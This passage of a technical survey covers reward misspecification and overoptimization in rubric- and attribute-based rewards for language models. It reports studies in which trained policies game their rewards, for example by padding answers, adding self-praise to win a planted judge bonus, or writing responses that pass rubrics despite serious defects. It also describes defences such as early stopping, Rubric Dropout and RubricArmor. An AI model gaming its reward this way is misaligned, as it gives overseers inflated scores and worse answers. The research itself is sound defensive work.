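Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimizer could still increase the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes, so the state would not be final.

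Suppose an answer has 100 words to divide between detail and warnings, and its value to the reader is √d + √w, where d is the number of words of detail and w the number of words of warnings. The tenth word of warning then adds more value than the fiftieth. Suppose also that the reward counts only the words of detail.

| Words of detail | Words of warnings | Reward | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
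| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. The reader benefits at first, because the original answer had too many warnings, but then loses more than they gained. Someone who tested this reward only on answers with up to 50 words of detail would find that it ranked them perfectly.

The loss stops at 10.0 here because an answer can't contain fewer than zero words of warnings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that people can end up worse off by any amount if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that no extreme state is both possible and good. Roughly, this holds when the benefit from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero.

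These assumptions fit some text responses well. Length limits force a choice between kinds of content, and an answer can't both commit firmly to a conclusion and stress how uncertain it is. Other qualities hardly compete with each other. For example, the correct dose of a drug takes no more words to state than a wrong one, so a reward for detail doesn't favor wrong doses, though it doesn't correct them either. A policy with room to improve may also get better at listed and omitted qualities together.

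The assumption of complete optimization also often fails. Choosing the best of 16 responses and reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model both stop far short of the highest possible reward. More of an attribute isn't always better either, since a response can have too much detail, although a developer can avoid this problem by defining the attribute as "has the right amount of detail".

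Finally, a language model's attribute scores are not as separate as the theorem requires. If an answer loses all its warnings, the model may score it lower for helpfulness even though no attribute mentions warnings. The halo effects and leakage that make attribute scores hard to interpret can therefore partly protect against missing attributes. A developer can't rely on this protection, because nobody specified which missing attributes the scores would reflect.

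Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while optimizing the others, which is difficult when nobody knows what the omitted attributes are. Penalizing drift is only a rough substitute. The other is to keep revising the reward to include the attributes people currently care about most. In the example, a developer who switched the reward to warnings once the answer had more than 50 words of detail would keep the answer close to the best split. If the optimizer wastes no resources, each revision guarantees an improvement as long as the next one comes before the state has moved too far.

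A contract can't provide for every event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that specifying a reward perfectly is routinely impossible for similar reasons, and that designers should plan for a mismatch between the reward and what they intended. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a judge with better information to fill it later. Revising a reward during training works the same way, but it assumes that people can recognise what the reward is missing.

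### Criteria that change during grading

People often discover their criteria only by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations in tweets and describe each in a sentence. The developers chose criteria, many suggested by GPT-4, and graded outputs as good or bad.

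The developers' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some developers added criteria after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. One developer gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, so that label reflected a standard the developer no longer held.

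People could also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone wanted outputs without hashtags, but one developer wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second developer's grades.

Of the two kinds of drift, only noticing a new kind of error shows that the list of attributes had a gap. A developer who relaxes a standard after seeing what the model can do has changed the target, and the original list may have been complete when they wrote it. A list fixed in advance can't allow for either kind of drift, and a policy that keeps producing new kinds of text gives people new reasons to revise it.

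The study had only nine developers, and each had at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it because the criteria depended on the outputs, which change whenever someone changes the model or the prompt. The study also offers some support for generated criteria, since eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted.

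### Expert-written and generated criteria

Where experts have written criteria, researchers can measure how many of those criteria a language model finds by itself. HealthBench allows this because each of its conversations has a physician-written rubric. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *RubricRAG* compared generated rubrics with the physicians' and found that the models captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Showing the models a few example rubrics helped modestly. Giving them rubrics for similar questions, or fine-tuning them on physicians' rubrics, helped more.

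*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares generated criteria with human ones on 1,147 pairs of responses from several fields. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of these criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't list it.

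The difference had a large effect on judgments. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a language model picked the response people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Generating more rubrics for the same instruction, or revising them repeatedly, did not close the gap. The benchmark results overstate how much the gap matters for ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected hard cases, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time, partly because they found that a response failed an essential criterion but still chose it.

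The missed criteria often concerned whether the model should do what the user literally asked. One user wanted Java code to convert any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic and specify which cases it handles. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and design patterns, and favoured a response that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The annotators wanted the response to ask for the missing interest rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured a response that assumed 3%.

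Generated criteria can also miss the value of leaving something out. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first generated rubrics ranked a model's scientific writing above that of human experts, partly because they penalised the experts for principled omissions. Repeatedly revising the prompt that produced the rubrics reversed the ranking. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a related gap in reviews of research papers. Every model criticised writing quality less often than human reviewers did, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

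A much larger set of generated criteria can cover most of what experts want. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studied legal and business reviews of companies and suppliers, with four tasks held out for testing. Its system searched the documents in several ways, such as going through each contract clause or following each company name across documents. It produced 336 to 478 criteria per task, which covered an average of 87.6% of the experts' 58 to 73 criteria. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5.

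Few people would use a rubric with 400 items, and the system was bad at choosing among them. Its 60 highest-ranked criteria covered 34.9% of the experts' criteria, while the best 60 would have covered 87.6%, as much as the full pool. The ranking favours criteria that resemble many others in the pool, so it places near-duplicates above unique requirements. A better ranking might recover much of the missing coverage.

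These coverage figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' study, the language model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched, and no person checked its decisions. A criterion can also cover the right topic but be so vague that an incorrect response passes it, as in an example from *RubricArmor* (2026). *GenRubric* (2026) therefore compares how the generated and expert rubrics rank the same responses. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) also measures how far apart their scores are, because two rubrics can rank responses in the same order even if one is much more lenient.

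### Improving a response with generated criteria

For training, it matters most whether satisfying the generated criteria also satisfies the experts' criteria. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this on 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible to pass every criterion in a generated rubric. The researchers counted how many of the physicians' criteria changed from fail to pass, subtracted the number that changed from pass to fail, and divided by the number that had failed at first. For example, if an answer failed ten of the physicians' criteria, and the edit fixed two but broke one that had passed, the result would be 10%.

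Editing answers to pass rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 fixed 11% of the physician criteria the answers had failed. With rubrics written by two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not clearly above zero. When GPT-5.6-Terra instead rewrote its answers to fail the generated criteria, they failed 55% to 70% of the physician criteria they had previously passed. Generated rubrics therefore seem much better for detecting a bad answer than for identifying what a good model's answer still lacks.

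When an answer failed a generated criterion and the model fixed only that failure, 82% to 87% of the edits did not improve the answer on any physician criterion. The generated and physician rubrics overlap mostly on things that a strong model already does.

The physicians' rubrics are a useful reference, but they have gaps too. Editing answers to pass them did little to raise the answers' scores on the generated rubrics either, so some of the unmet criteria in both sets of rubrics may be one writer's preferences. On the physicians' rubrics, answers written by physicians scored higher than deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time.

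The results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a small model on generated rubrics and got about the same HealthBench score as with physicians' rubrics. The strength of the model being improved may explain the difference. A seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 gives answers that omit many things any competent rubric would mention, so training on generated criteria can improve it a lot, while GPT-5.6-Terra already includes most of them. If this is right, generated rubrics will become less useful for training as models improve, unless the rubrics improve too.

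Generated rubrics may well improve. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates example responses, then adds overlooked requirements and removes shallow ones. On five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed 9% better with expert rubrics than those of the best competing method. A small model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest alternative. Both comparisons are with other generated rubrics, so they show progress but not how much of the gap to experts remains.

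Karkehabadi and colleagues' results suggest that a language model could generate a large pool of criteria and an expert could pick from it. The best 30 criteria in each pool would have covered 81.6% of the expert rubric. But the expert would have to read several hundred candidates, and seeing them could influence what the expert thinks matters, as the error list did for Hosking and colleagues' raters. Experts could avoid some of that influence by writing down their own criteria before looking at the pool.

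## Overoptimization of attribute-based rewards

Missing attributes and scoring errors matter more once a policy trains on the reward. Advocates of named attributes still expect these rewards to resist overoptimization, because a combiner with a few meaningful weights can learn fewer accidental patterns than a large network. Researchers have tested such rewards by optimizing policies against them and scoring the results with a separate judge.

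### Where a reward can be wrong

That argument concerns errors in the weights, but a reward can also be wrong for other reasons. Suppose people value a response at

V = Σ h_k a_k + u,

where a_k is how much of attribute k the response really has, h_k is the weight people give that attribute, and u is the value of everything the list leaves out. The reward model has its own weights λ_k, and its scorer measures each attribute with an error e_k, so it computes R = Σ λ_k (a_k + e_k). The difference is

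R − V = Σ (λ_k − h_k) a_k + Σ λ_k e_k − u.

The first sum contains the errors in the weights. Chance patterns in the data add little to this sum when a regression fits a few weights to thousands of choices.

The second sum contains the scorer's errors, which a short list of attributes does not limit. Any wording that makes the scorer overrate an attribute also raises the reward. In the GPT-3.5 version of the model by Go and colleagues, factuality has a weight of 0.187. If a policy learned a style that raised factuality scores by one standard deviation without making the answers more accurate, the reward for every answer would rise by 0.187.

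The last term, u, covers the qualities not on the list. Under the assumptions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, full optimization drives each of these qualities to its lowest possible value.

Fixing one error can leave a policy free to exploit another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimization and similar methods. A length correction changed how the win rate varied with the policy's drift from its starting point. But the policies still overoptimized, and the correction may have made this worse. ArmoRM's verbosity correction could have the same weakness.

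### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization directly would require people to rate a huge number of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a fixed six-billion-parameter model, the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

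They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For best-of-n selection, a formula gives it directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives 1.8 nats, the best of 256 gives 4.5, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows

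R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. In a hypothetical example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 responses. It falls to 0.75 when d is 3, or about 22,000 responses. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

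Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early, since the gold reward at any given distance from that policy was the same with or without the penalty. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the original policy than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

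Random scoring noise alone cannot explain the decline. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in reward is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than reward but never falls. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows larger in the unusual responses that optimization favours.

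Aouad and colleagues worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The logarithm appears because choosing the best of m random draws from a normal distribution gives an expected gain of about σ√(2 log m), and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. Letting K grow faster than log M risks overoptimization. The formula fitted the results well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

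This limit assumes that all of the reward model's information about quality comes from the comparisons, so an attribute-based model with a prompted scorer could exceed it.

### The gold-model test of compositional preference models

Go and colleagues used the gold-model method to compare their compositional models with a conventional one. They used the conventional reference models from their other tests as gold models. They fitted each type of reward model to labels from a gold model, then used it to select the best of n responses. The table gives the rank correlation, across values of n, between the average learned reward and the average gold reward of the selected responses.

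| Reward model | Largest n | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as scorer | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as scorer | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Conventional, Flan-T5-XL | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

A correlation of 1 means that the gold reward rose every time the learned reward did. The conventional model's correlation of 0.057 on SHP means that selecting for a higher learned reward had almost no consistent effect on the gold reward.

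The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5-XL models, which use the same network and the same range of n. GPT-3.5's nearly perfect scores cover only the first 1.8 nats, where even a poor reward model might improve the responses. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gains. If the learned reward rose by 3 and the gold reward by only 0.1, the correlation could still be 1. The gap between the learned and gold rewards widened with n for every model, but less for the compositional ones.

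The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the test cannot detect faults that the gold model misses. Best-of-n also only selects from what a small policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to write new kinds of text that exploit the scorer, and a test at 4.5 nats of selection gives little evidence of how well the reward would withstand such exploitation. The test is good evidence that a few fitted weights resist mild optimization better than a fine-tuned network does, at least when data are limited.

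Attribute scores can also show what optimization is changing. As n increased, scores for detail and for considering the user's context rose more than scores for readability. Beyond a certain n, the context score began to rise faster and ended up highest. A developer could then read some of the selected responses to check whether they actually considered the user's context more.

### Reinforcement learning with a weak judge

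In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues tested rubric rewards under full reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated rubrics for about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. In 10% of medical judgments and 20% of science judgments, GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as met when most of a stronger panel of judges marked it as unmet. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B was about 5%.

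The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored the policy's responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Because the prompts, responses and rubrics were the same, any difference between the panel's reward and the training reward had to come from the judges.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to pass. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly passes criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

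| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate includes random judge errors as well as hacking. A judge that makes random errors will newly pass some criteria even if the policy has learned nothing, and these errors make up a larger share of new passes once real improvement slows. The rewards are better evidence of hacking. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, graded by a different model using physicians' rubrics, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

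In medical runs with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini again rose by about 25 points.

### Three types of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify more than 53,000 criteria that the training judge had passed but the panel had unanimously rejected. The examples in the table are invented and use the earlier question about how to sleep better.

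| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends a regular bedtime and a dark bedroom | Recommends a regular bedtime |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that late caffeine disrupts sleep | "Watch your caffeine intake" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Recommends a quiet bedroom | Recommends a comfortable bedroom |

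GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models, and those proportions barely changed during training. The grading instructions already required the judge to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so a stricter instruction may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce the first type of error but would not affect the other two.

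### Planting a known error in the judge

The panel also consists of language models, and it agrees only moderately well with human experts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this uncertainty by deliberately adding an error to the reward. One judge scored each response normally, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a chosen feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format.

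They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature's bonus on a health dataset and an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. Training on the health data without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A single scoring error can therefore leave a model worse than it was before training, even with a sound rubric. However, the bonus was large and artificial, so the experiment does not show how often natural errors do this much damage.

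The policy began to exploit some reward errors much sooner than others. On the instruction-following data, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses. Training for quality therefore also reinforced the words. The same pattern appeared across the six runs. If it holds more widely, policies will tend to first exploit the errors that accompany real quality, likely including a bonus for length.

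### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge reduces scoring errors but cannot penalize a fault that the rubric does not mention. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 prompts. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

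| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's responses were nearly three times as long as the original model's. They covered more, but the judges found them padded, less relevant and less accurate.

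Even the judges without the rubric had instructions that listed the first five qualities in the table, emphasized factual errors, and specified that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize what the training had encouraged. The evaluation did not include human preferences between responses.

The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 in the table. The policy's HealthBench score had risen by about ten points, so it had improved by the physicians' criteria. The training probably made the responses worse in ways the rubrics missed, but 78.4% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would prefer the original.

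The researchers suspect that the rubrics rewarded inclusion too heavily. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are correct or whether the response avoids something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

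The explanation is plausible because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. But the evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. When the responses to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they also tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy may have made more errors only because it made more claims. Researchers could test the explanation by training on the same criteria with rebalanced weights. Li and colleagues' results suggest that adding criteria for faults is not an easy fix, since it lowered their HealthBench score.

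A response can exploit gaps in a rubric even when no model has been trained against it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses impossible tasks, each with a record of which claims an answer may and may not make. On 45 selected tasks, adversarial answers exploited the rubrics from even the most resistant generator 36% of the time, but never exploited rubrics that followed the record. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers verify the answers. Three verification setups gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same rubrics, answers and judge's scores.

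### Stopping training early

The simplest fix is to stop training before the policy gets worse, but the training reward doesn't show when that is about to happen. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require another judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to a prompt. They then measure the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy behaves more as if it had the rubric.

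In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, this happened at step 250, when the HealthBench score was 29.1%. Stopping there would have avoided the later fall to 27.7%. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge helped more, giving a final score of 31.6%.

Early stopping doesn't correct the reward, and this signal cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. The judges disliked the policy from this run when they did not have the rubric.

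### Rubric Dropout

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step but keeps at least three. Rewards for all responses to the same prompt are based on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on separate test prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The late scores are averaged over steps 400 to 600.

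| Test | Highest score without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the policy's decline but hardly raised its peak score. On ResearchQA, the policy fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. On both tests, the peak score without dropout was higher than the late score with it. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer doesn't know when to stop training.

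The method adds noise to the reward without changing what it favours on average, because every criterion is equally likely to stay and so keeps the same share of influence. Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always either 0 or 10, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, though they present this as intuition.

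Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one remains. Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, which cuts that chance to 50%. In the reported comparisons, this raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Some of these gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the four-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts, where the two runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout scored 23.2%. Block Dropout scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair. The science results are more convincing, since dropout improved the late score at all three model sizes, by up to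 7 points.

Dropout leaves most of the judging errors in place. In the late medical results for Qwen3-8B, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion. Giving more weight instead to the criteria on which responses differ most produced a late score of 27.0%, lower than the score with no fix applied.

### Attacking the rubric before training

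Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before a policy does. (Haocheng Yang, who led this work, is not the Minglai Yang who led the work on Rubric Dropout.) Their system, RubricArmor, repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. **Attack.** A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate model confirms the defect.
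2. **Repair.** A language model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still there.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

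The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs from reward-model benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with rubrics from a single prompt to 77.1% with RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%, so writing out the bad responses helped. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7.

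The researchers also trained three small policies on rubrics from several methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its advantage remained after corrections for length and formatting, which suggests that it didn't come from padded answers. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they did not report how the training reward and a stronger judge's score changed during training.

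RubricArmor can fix only the defects that its attacker produces and its other models detect. A policy may learn a different way to exploit the rubric after thousands of training steps, when the rubric no longer changes. Revising the rubric during training, as Rezaei and colleagues do, could catch some of these exploits.

### Criteria for the highest-scoring responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward needs to be most accurate for the best responses. With a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the ideal policy's responses come from the top tenth by reward, and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. Errors in ranking poor responses therefore hardly matter,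 as long as none of them gets a high reward.

The theory treats the learned reward as a function of true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same reward. In practice, one bad response may contain a trick that fools the scorer while an equally bad one does not. A scorer that ranks excellent responses correctly could still be fooled this way.

To score the best responses more accurately, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong responses and add criteria that distinguished them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics. The table shows the trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, in percent.

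| Responses used to refine the rubrics | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One pair from a better model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that refining the rubrics with better and more varied responses also reduced overoptimization in longer training runs. They deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the criteria and to judge the winners, so that differences in preference would not confound the comparison, but this also hides any fault that GPT-4.1 misses. The rise in HealthBench score from 30.0% to 35.1% is a more independent sign of improvement.

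Yang, Zhang and colleagues included this method in their tests of RubricArmor. It averaged 74.0%, about three points below RubricArmor but higher than the other methods. Comparing strong responses shows what makes one better than another, but those responses may not contain the tricks a policy would learn, which attacks look for directly. Neither method makes the judge more accurate, though clearer criteria may leave it less room for error.

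### Which kinds of overoptimization attributes prevent

Named attributes reduce the overoptimization that comes from fitting a large network to limited preference data. The best evidence is the comparison between the two Flan-T5-XL models, which covers only best-of-n selection up to 4.5 nats. A rubric with assigned weights also avoids this problem because nothing is fitted to preference data, but its weights can be wrong from the start, as the heavy weight on inclusion may be.

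Attributes make scoring errors easier to see but don't prevent them. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify three types of error because the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion. With a single overall score, they would have seen only that two judges increasingly disagreed. They also needed a stronger panel to check the verdicts, because the training judge's own scores would have suggested steady progress.

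Optimization can make responses worse overall by degrading qualities missing from the attribute list, and the attribute scores won't reveal this even if they are all correct. Detecting the problem requires judging whole responses without the list. People should do at least some of this judging, since language models may overlook the same qualities.

It is still unclear whether attributes make a reward safer overall under full reinforcement learning. Mahmoud et al. and Rubric Dropout trained policies only on rubric rewards, so their results do not show whether an ordinary reward model would have held up better or worse.
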